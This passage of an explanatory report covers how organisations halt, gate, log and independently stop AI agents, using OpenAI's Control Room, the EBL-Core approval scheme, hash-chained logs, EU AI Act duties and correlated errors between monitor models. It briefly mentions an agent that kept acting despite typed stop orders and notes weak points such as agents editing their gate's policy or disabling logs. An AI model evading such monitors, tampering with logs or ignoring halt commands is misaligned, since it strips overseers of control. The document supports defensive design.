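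Interrupts add little overhead when nothing goes wrong, apart from the monitoring, which can take a lot of computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports 20% extra computing during development at OpenAI. An interrupt can also leave work half done. If a manager halts a batch of suspensions partway through, somebody has to find out which claimants the system had already processed.

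### A delay before the effect becomes final

An organisation can instead let the agent run at full speed but hold each action for an hour before it takes effect. In the example above, the operator halts the agent after 125 seconds and cancels all 2,500 actions while they are still waiting. The number of actions that take effect is the rate multiplied by any time by which the delay exceeds the hold.

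The table applies this to four cases, all at 20 actions a second. The last case uses the times from OpenAI's September incident, though the model's actual rate of action is unknown.

| Case | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Actions before the halt | Final with a one-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 s | 30 s | 35 s | 2,500 | 0 |
| Instant halt | 60 s | 30 s | 0 s | 1,800 | 0 |
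| Fast monitor that halts without asking | 5 s | 0 s | 35 s | 800 | 0 |
| September incident | 15 min | 3 min | 2.5 h | 201,600 | 129,600 |

A hold is therefore very effective against mistakes that someone notices within the hour, and much less so against those that take longer to notice. Unlike a gate, a hold lets the action go ahead if nobody intervenes before the time runs out. The welfare agency's list of suspensions that take effect on Friday is a hold, so it does little for the 160 claimants whose cases the caseworker never opens.

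The main drawback of a one-hour hold is that it delays every acceptable action. At 20 actions a second, 72,000 are waiting at any moment. A ten-step task in which each step needs the final result of the one before would take at least ten hours. An organisation will probably want to hold only actions where a mistake would do much more harm than the wait.

Some system also has to be able to delay the effect. An email program can keep deleted messages in a bin for a few weeks before erasing them. If an outside bank settles payments immediately, the company has to hold the payment instruction before sending it.

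The month's notice in HMRC's revised Child Benefit checks is a much longer hold. It gives the claimant, who knows most about the case, a chance to prevent a mistake, but it also means HMRC pays ineligible claimants for up to a month longer.

### Rollback afterwards

Once an effect is final, the organisation can only try to reverse it or make up for it. *“Canceled” Doesn't Mean It Didn't Happen* (Bartak, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, distinguishes several operations that software might put behind a single "cancel" button. Stopping the later steps of a task leaves the earlier ones in place. Restoring a file brings back its old contents. The sender of a message cannot take it back and can only compensate, for instance with a correction or an apology.

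Restoring an earlier version can erase good changes made since. Suppose an agent wrongly edits a document at 9:00 and a colleague adds a page at 10:00. If the company restores the version from before 9:00, it erases the colleague's page too. Bartak recommends that the software check for later changes in the same operation that restores the old version. A separate, earlier check could miss an edit made between the check and the restore.

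Sometimes the organisation does not know whether there is anything to reverse. If the connection fails before a mail service confirms a message, the message may or may not have been sent, and an agent that automatically retries could send it twice. Bartak would mark the message as uncertain, check with the mail service whether it was sent, and block automatic resending until the service replies.

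Rollback doesn't delay acceptable actions, which makes it attractive for actions that are easy to reverse. The organisation pays for backups and staff time, and the people affected bear the harm until the action is reversed. Rollback can do almost nothing about disclosure. If a stranger receives a company's customer database, the company can ask them to delete it but cannot check whether they kept a copy.

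### A system-wide halt

When an organisation does not know which actions are at fault, it may want to stop everything an agent or model is doing. It can end the model's output, revoke the credentials used to access other systems, or both.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) says that the company's system of the same name connects every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. A running job must repeatedly request more model output, and at the next request the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.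 The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a stored copy of permissions that can be slightly out of date, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This prevents a model from continuing just because its off switch is broken. But a fault in Control Room can also stop OpenAI's frontier research, a considerable drawback that the company seems willing to accept.

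The 35 seconds run from when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job until the model's output ends. The model's effects may continue well after that. The figure excludes the time taken to notice the problem, which was up to 15 minutes in September. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's products for customers, which, according to 凤凰网, have separate arrangements for taking a model out of service.

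Suppose the welfare agency's agent sends the payment system a file of 500 suspensions, and an operator stops the model's output ten seconds later. The payment system has already accepted the file, runs on its own computers, and needs nothing more from the model. It will carry out all 500 suspensions unless the operator also cancels the file there. Stopping the model also doesn't stop a script that the agent has started on another machine, or a second agent that is acting on a message from the first. Whoever orders a halt, whether an engineer or a government, needs a list of the systems that may still be acting on earlier instructions.

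Revoking an agent's credentials stops some of its actions. A script that needs the agent's password for each new request will fail at the next one, even if the script is still running. But revocation does not recall a file that the payment system has already accepted, and some services check a credential only at login, so an open session can continue for a while. Revocation also cuts off every other program that uses the same credential. An agency that gives each agent its own credential can shut one out without stopping the week's benefit payments.

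## How is an approval tied to the exact action, and what must the log record?

An agent's credential shows that it may use the payment system, but not that anyone approved the particular payment it is about to make. Organisations often get that approval by having a person read the request and click "approve", but the software acts some time later.

Suppose a finance manager approves a payment of £7,500 to a supplier at 10:00, and the money leaves at 10:20. In those 20 minutes, the agent might wrongly change the account number, the company might lower its payment limit to £5,000, or a colleague might pay the same invoice by hand. In each case, the company would make a payment it should have stopped, even though the manager's decision was reasonable at 10:00.

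### What can change after an approval

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for AI agents as checking something in one step and acting on it in the next, assuming nothing has changed in between. An attacker can exploit the gap, but an ordinary program updating a record at the wrong moment can also cause an error. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes follow-up work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

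Human approval usually lengthens the gap. In the welfare example, a caseworker might approve a suspension on Monday, the claimant might upload proof of entitlement on Wednesday, and the system might stop the payments on Friday. *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)* (Das, 2026) lists other weaknesses of using a click or an email as approval: someone can forge it, reuse it for a second action, or apply it to an action with different consequences from the one the approver had in mind. The document is an early draft, and Das has filed patent applications for a remedy, but these weaknesses are real whether or not the remedy works.

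A system can tie an approval to the exact action and the facts behind it, so that a change in either cancels the approval.

### One payment through EBL-Core

*From Intent to Execution Grant*, the proposed standard that defines an execution boundary, describes one such scheme, EBL-Core. Its worked example is a request from a company's treasury to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, to a recipient called Alice. The request is valid for 1,000 seconds (just under 17 minutes).

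The software first turns the request into one fully specified action: send 7,500 USDC from a named account to Alice on a named network, with a fee of at most 25. The action cannot leave a choice open, such as "whichever network is cheapest". If any detail changes after the decision, EBL-Core treats the result as a different action that needs a new decision.

The action must then satisfy two policies. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000 USDC, and the operational policy, which the company can adjust more freely, caps them at 9,000, so the effective limit is 9,000. If a local manager raised the operational limit to 12,000, the effective limit would be 10,000, because local rules can add to the root policy's requirements but cannot remove or reinterpret them.

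The root policy also requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy requires a record that enough people have approved the transfer. The software gives each requirement one of five statuses: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Any status other than "valid" leads to a refusal.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) explains why this strictness is useful. Software often treats a failed search as a negative answer, for example by treating a warehouse as full because its database timed out. The paper proposes recording separately whether a search failed, returned old data, or worked and found nothing. Even a search that worked and found nothing is good evidence only if the source would have contained the record. HMRC's Child Benefit checks illustrate this, because the travel data could never have shown a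 return across the Irish land border. The paper reports no controlled experiment.

However, a refusal can cause harm. EBL-Core refuses the proposed action when a document is missing, so if that action is paying a benefit, the claimant is not paid.

### The decision in symbols

Wu and colleagues write the decision as a function:

`Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)`

The inputs are in the brackets, apart from the root policy K, and the results are on the right.

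| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | The decision procedure | The program that checks the transfer |
| K | The root policy | Version 3: at most 10,000 USDC, from an enabled and funded account |
| P | The operational policy | Version 17: at most 9,000 USDC |
| I | The request, in structured form, from someone entitled to make it | Send Alice up to 10,000 USDC within 1,000 seconds |
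| x | The exact action | Send Alice 7,500 USDC, with a fee of at most 25 |
| Ev | All the evidence | The approved list, a snapshot of the balance and the approval record |
| Ctx | The context, meaning any current facts the decision depends on | The account is enabled and holds 10,000 USDC |
| t | The time of the decision | 100 seconds after the request became valid |
| d | The decision, allow or deny | Allow |
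| r | A code for the main reason | "OK" |
| π | The derivation, a step-by-step record of how the decision follows from the inputs | Three valid pieces of evidence and the rule that permits the transfer |

The procedure may use only these inputs. It cannot read a hidden clock, look anything up online or ask an AI model, so the same inputs always give the same decision and reason. If an action fails several checks, the reason code gives the first failure in a fixed order. A properly documented transfer of 9,500 USDC would pass the root policy but fail the operational one, and the code would show the treasury that the lower operational limit blocked it.

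### From a decision to a payment

After an "allow" decision, the payment still needs a grant. The software first writes the decision, its reason and its expiry time into an Execution Release Contract, along with a fingerprint of each input (a short code that changes if the input changes). A separate component then checks the contract and issues the grant, which permits this one transfer once.

When the payment software tries to use the grant, it repeats the checks. If the recipient is now Bob, the action's fingerprint no longer matches and the software refuses. It also refuses if the evidence has expired or if either policy has a new version, even a more permissive one. If everything matches, the software makes the payment and marks the grant as used in one indivisible step. Without that, another program could change the balance or revoke the grant between the checks and the payment.

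The strictness will cause false stops. In the example, the context includes the account balance. If a different payment of 100 USDC leaves the account before the treasury uses its grant, the remaining 9,900 easily covers the transfer, but EBL-Core blocks it because the context has changed. The software could decide again with the new balance and the same human approvals, so nobody would need to approve the transfer twice. On a busy account it might have to do this for most payments, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

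This treatment of new evidence would help in the welfare example. If the agency adds the claimant's Wednesday upload to the evidence, Monday's approval no longer matches, and the agency has to decide again before Friday's suspension. This works only if the payment system checks for new documents at the moment of suspension, because an upload sitting unread in another department's inbox doesn't change the fingerprint.

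### What the tests covered

Wu and colleagues built a small version of EBL-Core in Python for this one type of transfer. They ran 34 static vectors (fixed test inputs with known correct answers), including malformed requests, forbidden amounts and expired evidence. All 34 gave the expected decision and reason. Another 15 checks, on altered contracts and on grants that were used, expired or revoked, also gave the expected results.

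They then tested what happens when several programs try to use the same grant. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests arrived together, and the software accepted exactly one and refused the other 31, so it made no double payment. In another 100 trials, one program tried to revoke a grant while a second tried to use it, and no payment followed a revocation.

The simultaneous attempts are the more informative test, since agents often retry a request when a reply is slow. But all the attempts went through one program that kept its grants in memory. Wang (2026) studied a similar single-use approval in *ZeroGate* and warns that two regional databases could both accept a copy of the same approval if each keeps its own list of used ones. A unique serial number on the approval prevents this only if both regions check it against a shared record.

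The program's perfect score on the 34 vectors shows only that it follows the rules, because the same people wrote the rules, the program and the expected answers. The vectors did expose one ambiguity during development, when the decision program and the separate program that verifies its results classified an empty recipient field differently, one as a malformed request and the other as a mismatch with the request. No AI agent proposed any of the payments and no real money moved, so the tests don't measure how often the program misses mistakes that agents actually make.

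Wu and colleagues are candid about what EBL-Core cannot prove:

- that the structured request says what the person meant
- that the evidence is true
- that the root policy is complete and sensible
- that every route to the payment passes through the check
- that nobody has stolen the keys or corrupted the people who set policy and supply evidence
- that the payment system carries out the command correctly and the result is the intended one

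If a clerk picked the wrong Alice from the address book, EBL-Core would ensure only that the money went to the Alice the clerk picked. It also would not have prevented HMRC's wrongful suspensions if the root policy had accepted travel records as proof of emigration. The evidence for those suspensions was poor, so they would have been wrong even if each action had matched its approval exactly. EBL-Core addresses the narrower problem of actions changing after approval, which is a real problem for agents that rewrite their own plans.

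### Approving earlier

An organisation could do most of the checking in advance if doing it all at the last moment is slow. Wang, whose company Ond Holdings developed ZeroGate, measured the effect on 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The software either requested approval when a worker program was ready to upload the file, or only had to check a signed approval it already had for that exact file and destination.

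| Uploads at once | Final step, approval requested then | Final step, approval prepared earlier | Whole process, approval requested at the end | Whole process, approval prepared earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The figures for the final step are 95th percentiles (95% of uploads took no longer), and those for the whole process are averages. Preparing approvals made the final step much shorter but the whole process much longer, mostly because approved uploads waited in a batch. Preparing approvals makes sense for an action that has to wait anyway, such as publishing a finished report at a fixed hour, but it does not help an agent that learns the details of its next action only a moment before taking it.

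An earlier approval also leaves more time for the facts to change. Wang points out that fingerprints may not reveal this, because an approval and the local copy of a policy can match when both are out of date. For facts that change often, the final check has to query the original source, which uses up some of the time saved.

### What a useful log entry contains

An Execution Release Contract shows that an action met the conditions for release, but not what happened afterwards. It would be the same whether the payment succeeded or failed a second later. An organisation needs a fuller record to investigate a mistake or respond to a claimant's appeal.

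| What to record | In the welfare example | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Suspend the payment on claim 4417 from Friday | Whether the action matched what the system proposed |
| The inputs and the model version | The travel record, the result of the payroll search, model version 3.2 | Whether a bad record or a new model caused the error |
| The rule applied | Threshold of 0.8, policy version 12 | Which other cases have the same fault |
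| The person, their decision and what they saw | The caseworker's ID, the documents on the screen, "approved" or "overrode", and the reason | Whether the reviewer had the evidence to disagree |
| The times | Opened 10:02:10, approved 10:02:16, suspended Friday 18:00 | How long the review took and how old the facts were |
| The effect | The payment system's confirmation | Whether the suspension actually happened |

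The information the reviewer saw is probably the easiest item to leave out of the log. If the log recorded only "suspended by officer", entries from HMRC's 2024 pilot and its 2025 rollout would look identical, even though only the pilot's staff had searched payroll records first.

The log should record version numbers because an agent's behaviour can change even when nobody in the organisation has modified it. Song's examples are a provider retiring a model, a policy owner revising a rule, and a data source changing its format. An investigator can then see whether the errors began on the day of such a change.

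A complete record also lets a second program replay a decision by recomputing it from the recorded inputs. The EBL-Core verifier did this for every static vector. Replay works for a gate with fixed rules, but an AI model may not produce the same proposal twice from the same inputs, so the log must contain the proposal itself.

### Writing the entry before the action

If software writes its log entry before it acts, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of an action that may not have happened. Staff can use that entry to check, for example, whether a payment went through. If the software acts first, a crash is much harder to repair, because it leaves an action with no record and staff have no reason to look for it.

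Wang's ZeroGate writes its log entry before releasing a request. In one database transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing, it marks the approval as used, deducts the action from any quota and records a receipt. The receipt therefore proves only that the gate allowed an attempt, so the organisation needs a second entry to record the action's effect.

That second entry is more trustworthy if it comes from the system that received the request. In Wang's Azure test, the software retrieved the uploaded files separately and compared them with the approved contents, and all 4,800 matched. An agent's message that it has finished a task is much weaker evidence.

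This order also means that an agency must decide what the software should do when the log is unavailable. If every action requires an entry, a full log disk will stop the week's benefit payments. But if the software carries on, it will act without a record, and an attacker could disable the log first to avoid leaving one. An agency might reasonably let routine payments continue through a log failure but hold new suspensions.

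### How chained entries reveal tampering

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake. One defence is to chain the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so a change to one entry alters every later fingerprint.

In a simplified example, each fingerprint is the last two digits of the payment plus three times the previous fingerprint, starting from zero. Suppose the log holds payments of £40, £25 and £60, and someone later changes the £25 to £85.

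| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| £40 | 40 | 40 |
| £25, later £85 | 45 | 05 |
| £60 | 95 | 75 |

An auditor who wrote down 95 will see that the log now gives 75, even without a copy of the payments. With this toy rule, a forger could easily adjust another payment to get back to 95. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

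The auditor's note is essential because a forger who controls the entire log can change an old entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving the chain internally consistent. Deleting the most recent entries has the same effect. The organisation therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone who cannot edit the log and whom the log's administrators cannot overrule.

### What overrides and timings reveal

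A log of individual decisions can also show whether anyone is really reviewing them. A caseworker who approves 200 suspensions in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, too little time to read a claimant's file. If suspensions take effect unless somebody objects, recording when the caseworker opens each case shows which cases nobody opened.

A complete absence of refusals is another warning sign, but its strength depends on the number of cases. If a reviewer refuses a share *p* of cases, and cases are independent of each other, then

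probability of no refusals in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the hypothetical example of 1,000 suspensions, the selective check blocked 64, or 6.4%. A reviewer who blocked cases at that rate would approve 50 in a row about 3.7% of the time, and 100 in a row about once in 750 attempts. An agency that saw 100 straight approvals would have good reason to investigate.

The agency should not immediately conclude that the reviewer is careless. Suppose a better reviewer also catches 15 of the 20 harmful suspensions but never blocks an acceptable one. This reviewer refuses only 1.5% of cases and would approve 100 in a row about 22% of the time. The chance of 500 straight approvals is about 1 in 2,000. When errors are rare, an agency needs several hundred decisions from each reviewer before a lack of refusals is good evidence of carelessness.

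Timings are also imperfect evidence of careful review. A reviewer may leave a case open during lunch, and one who knows the agency measures reading time can wait before clicking. Even a reviewer who spends a long time on an approval screen may miss the harmful detail.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period, and banks keep these logs as part of the records that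 financial regulation already requires.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for decisions about people. HMRC began its suspensions in August 2025, and its count of which claimants had been eligible ran to late July 2026. An organisation that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the first entries in February 2026. The Act requires logs to be kept for a suitable period, which arguably rules this out for benefit decisions, but the only period it specifies is six months.

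For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 12 of the Act lists the minimum contents of the log, including the people who verified each match. For recruitment, credit and welfare systems, it gives only the general purposes the log must serve. A provider could plausibly satisfy those purposes with a log that records the system's outputs in detail but omits what the reviewer saw.

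None of these duties applies yet. An amendment adopted in 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

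The details of logging will come largely from technical standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including record-keeping. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator who thinks the provider does not comply has to show why.

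The standards bodies have finished one standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management system, not logging. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

Two logging standards were still under development in July 2026, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). The European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its international companion, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by early June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

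The European draft covers which events to log, how to store and protect them, and what providers must tell deployers. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or surroundings. The draft's only heading for the people involved in review is in its part on remote biometric identification, as in the Act. An employer or welfare agency that wants a record of what its reviewers saw will probably have to design one itself.

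### The limits of a log

A log entry, even one that the software writes before acting, prevents harm only if a gate blocks the action when the entry is missing, or if someone reads the entry in time to intervene.

A log can also preserve errors. If a travel record wrongly shows that a claimant left the country, the log will store that record and the chain of fingerprints will protect it from later changes. Staff should therefore correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, so that an investigator can see both what the agency first believed and what it later learned.

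A detailed log can also do harm if it leaks. A welfare agency's log would hold incomes, illnesses and travel histories, and an agent's log may include private emails or passwords the agent came across. An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping only the documents' fingerprints in the main log and storing the documents themselves somewhere more restricted. EBL-Core permits this for its contracts.

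However, a fingerprint does not always hide the data it was made from. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a thief can calculate the fingerprint of every one and look for a match. Adding a long, secret random value to each date before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

Separate storage also lets an agency delete a claimant's documents without breaking the chain. But after that nobody can replay the decision, and if the claimant later disputes it, the log will prove only that the agency considered some evidence, not what the evidence was. The agency should therefore keep the documents until the deadline for appeals has passed and any open appeal is closed.

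## What makes a stop independent?

A stop needs to be separate from the system it halts, much as a log is protected from its own administrators when an outsider holds a copy of its latest fingerprint. A stop lacks this separation if it runs on the same server as the system, since a crash would disable both, or if it relies on the system's own description of what it is doing. It also lacks separation if the person in charge of it fears for their job or works for a company that loses money whenever they use it.

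Independence can be technical, informational, organisational or financial. A stop can easily have one kind without the others, so an organisation has to test for each.

### A test for each kind

A stop is technically independent if it has its own process and credentials and shares no component whose failure would disable both it and the system. Operators can test this with a drill in which they crash or disconnect the system and then try to use the stop. Summer Yue's typed orders to OpenClaw would fail this test, but killing its processes would pass. A drill is a more reliable way to check independence than a system diagram, as OpenAI learned when its automatic shutdown failed.

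A check is informationally independent if it does not rely on what the system reports about itself. To test this, an organisation can change the system's description of a sample case without changing the facts, and see whether the check's verdict changes. If a gate accepts an agent's label of "existing supplier", a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict. A gate that looks up the account in the company's own records is more independent. HMRC's payroll check was informationally independent because its evidence came from employers rather than airlines.

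Organisational independence means that a reviewer can say no without penalty. The best evidence is what happened to the last few reviewers who did. If nobody has ever said no, an auditor can look at who sets the reviewers' targets and who decides their promotions. Volume targets like Robodebt's are a warning sign.

An organisation can test for financial independence by working out who bears the losses from an hour's halt and who bears the losses from an hour's mistakes. If the deployer bears the losses from the halt while strangers bear those from the mistakes, the deployer has a reason to delay stopping. Financial independence is the hardest kind to achieve in full because almost any deployer loses something by stopping, and that difficulty is one argument for giving outsiders a role.

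### The reference monitor

Much of the thinking on technical independence comes from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

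- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The computer always invokes it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Under the second requirement, Anderson counts any programs that run while the check is suspended as part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and fully tested. A company whose maintenance scripts can move money without passing the payment gate would have to protect and test those scripts as carefully as the gate.

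Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that limit when most parts of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. The operating system itself did not meet the size requirement for a monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. A large AI model fails that requirement by a far wider margin, because nobody can analyse how it will respond to every input. This is a good reason to put a small fixed program at the action boundary, even if a model advises that program.

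Anderson was also sceptical of hiring experts to attack a system as proof of its security. They may find a flaw, but if they don't, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* applies the idea to AI agents by requiring that the mechanism that decides be outside the authority of the component it governs. An agent with permission to edit its gate's policy would break this principle. But a reference monitor only enforces its list, so it will allow a foolish action that the list permits.

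### Protection layers in industry

In a chemical plant, an ordinary control system adjusts valves and heaters to keep the process running. A separate safety system shuts the process down if readings reach dangerous levels. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries. The details here come from the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), which the IEC has since revised.

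Designers must keep the control system separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless they build the control system to the safety standard. They must normally also provide a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety system's computer. If the two systems share a valve or sensor whose failure could cause the dangerous event, the designers must analyse the risk, because the same failure could also prevent the safety system from responding.

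The IEC also limits how much protection designers can attribute to the ordinary control system. Its "risk reduction factor" must stay below 10, so designers have to assume that it fails to prevent more than one in ten of the dangerous events it should stop. One reason is that the control system may have caused the event. A company that applied this rule to AI agents would assume that an agent's instructions fail to prevent more than one in ten harmful actions, however well the agent did in tests.

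Separate equipment can still fail for the same reason. The IEC's example is a substance that might clog both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors. People can also be a shared cause of failure. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, advises extra care when one team maintains both the control and safety systems, including separate documents and procedures. It adds that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, so keeping them apart lets engineers update one without disturbing the other. The same argument applies to agents, whose models and instructions may change every few weeks.

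Separate systems can also fail together if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system in the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that can shut down detector equipment independently of the routine controls. In 2008, an electrical fault elsewhere in CERN's collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. If engineers had sized two separate safeguards from that analysis, both would have been too small.

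### Emergency stops

The red button on a factory machine is the most familiar independent stop. The ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override the machine's other functions without impairing protections such as the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until a person resets the button, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

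The standard calls the emergency stop "a complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. A guard over a blade protects a worker who hasn't noticed the danger, while an emergency stop helps only after someone has noticed it and reached the button. Yue found that a kill switch for an AI agent has the same limitation.

ISO also requires that a worker be able to press the button without having to consider the consequences. Machine designers achieve this by making the stop safe, for example by keeping power on a magnetic clamp so that it does not drop the workpiece. Few organisations could promise the same for automated decisions. A manager will understandably hesitate to halt a welfare agency's payment system when doing so may leave thousands of people without money.

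### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Stopping a system is sometimes as dangerous as the fault that prompted the stop. An aircraft's flight control software cannot just switch off in the air, so something else has to take over. In the Simplex design, a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one that nobody can fully verify.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. In the example, engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove the same for a much faster one.

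1. The fast program runs first, in its own compartment, and can rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any.
2. A small verified program checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job.

The output is always correct, and usually fast. Sha points out that this would remain true if a person replaced the fast program.

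In an aircraft, software often cannot tell whether a steering command is the best one. Simplex therefore makes an easier check, whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after the command. If so, it accepts the complex controller's command. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to stay within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service.

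Three things need proof: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs in time, and the simple part works despite the expected faults. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's earlier work, Foo concludes that reliability depends more on a simple, dependable core than on the degree of diversity.

For an agent that edits files, the simple controller could be a program that restores the last good version, and the gate would allow only edits that this program can undo. For the welfare agency, the controller could be a rule to keep paying last week's amount. This rule is easy to verify as software, but it will sometimes pay people who are no longer entitled. The agency also has no equivalent of step 2, because checking that someone is entitled may take as much work as deciding it.

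### The arithmetic of shared failure

Organisations often add a second check, assuming that the two miss rates multiply. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

Suppose instead that 20% of each check's misses have a common cause, such as an out-of-date database that both use. The common cause makes both checks miss in 2% of cases. Each check also misses another 8% for unrelated reasons, and those misses coincide in 0.08² = 0.64% of cases. Together the checks miss about 2.6%, more than two and a half times the 1% that independent checks would miss.

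For *n* checks that each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, where a share *s* of the misses has a cause common to all of them,

joint miss rate ≈ *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)ⁿ.

The table uses a miss rate of 10% for every check.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 1.40% | 0.59% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
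| 100% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

With a common share of 20%, adding checks cannot bring the joint miss rate below 2%. Reducing the common share to 5% lowers it to 1.4% with only two checks. *SAGE (2026)*, a proposed framework of safeguards for generative AI, proves more generally that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the shared failure. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)*, a design for keeping AI systems within the law, accordingly spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

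### Two models as two checks

Two AI models trained on similar data are likely to share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The study did not estimate how likely two models are to miss the same harmful action.

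Yang (2026) measured that directly in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 sample actions by AI agents, 560 of which a gate should block. Two of Anthropic's Claude models each missed 10.5% of the 560. Actions that a model referred to a person counted as caught. If the models' errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. In the formula above, that corresponds to a common share of about 46%.

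Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage for pairs from different vendors once the records reliably identified which model had answered. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Some actions may be hard for any model to assess, but Yang could not settle how much of the overlap this explains, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

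A set of 174 pattern-matching rules worked better as a second check than another model did. Alone, the rules missed 13.4% of harmful actions, more than the Claude model Yang paired them with. Together, the rules and the Claude model missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A company that chose its second check by individual accuracy would have picked another model and let through about four times as many harmful actions.

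Yang does not claim to have proved that the rules and models fail independently, because the samples were too small. Even a completely independent check can miss most harmful actions. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which the rules did not cover well. Nobody adapted the test actions to the checks, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

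### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of software that several people had a chance to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

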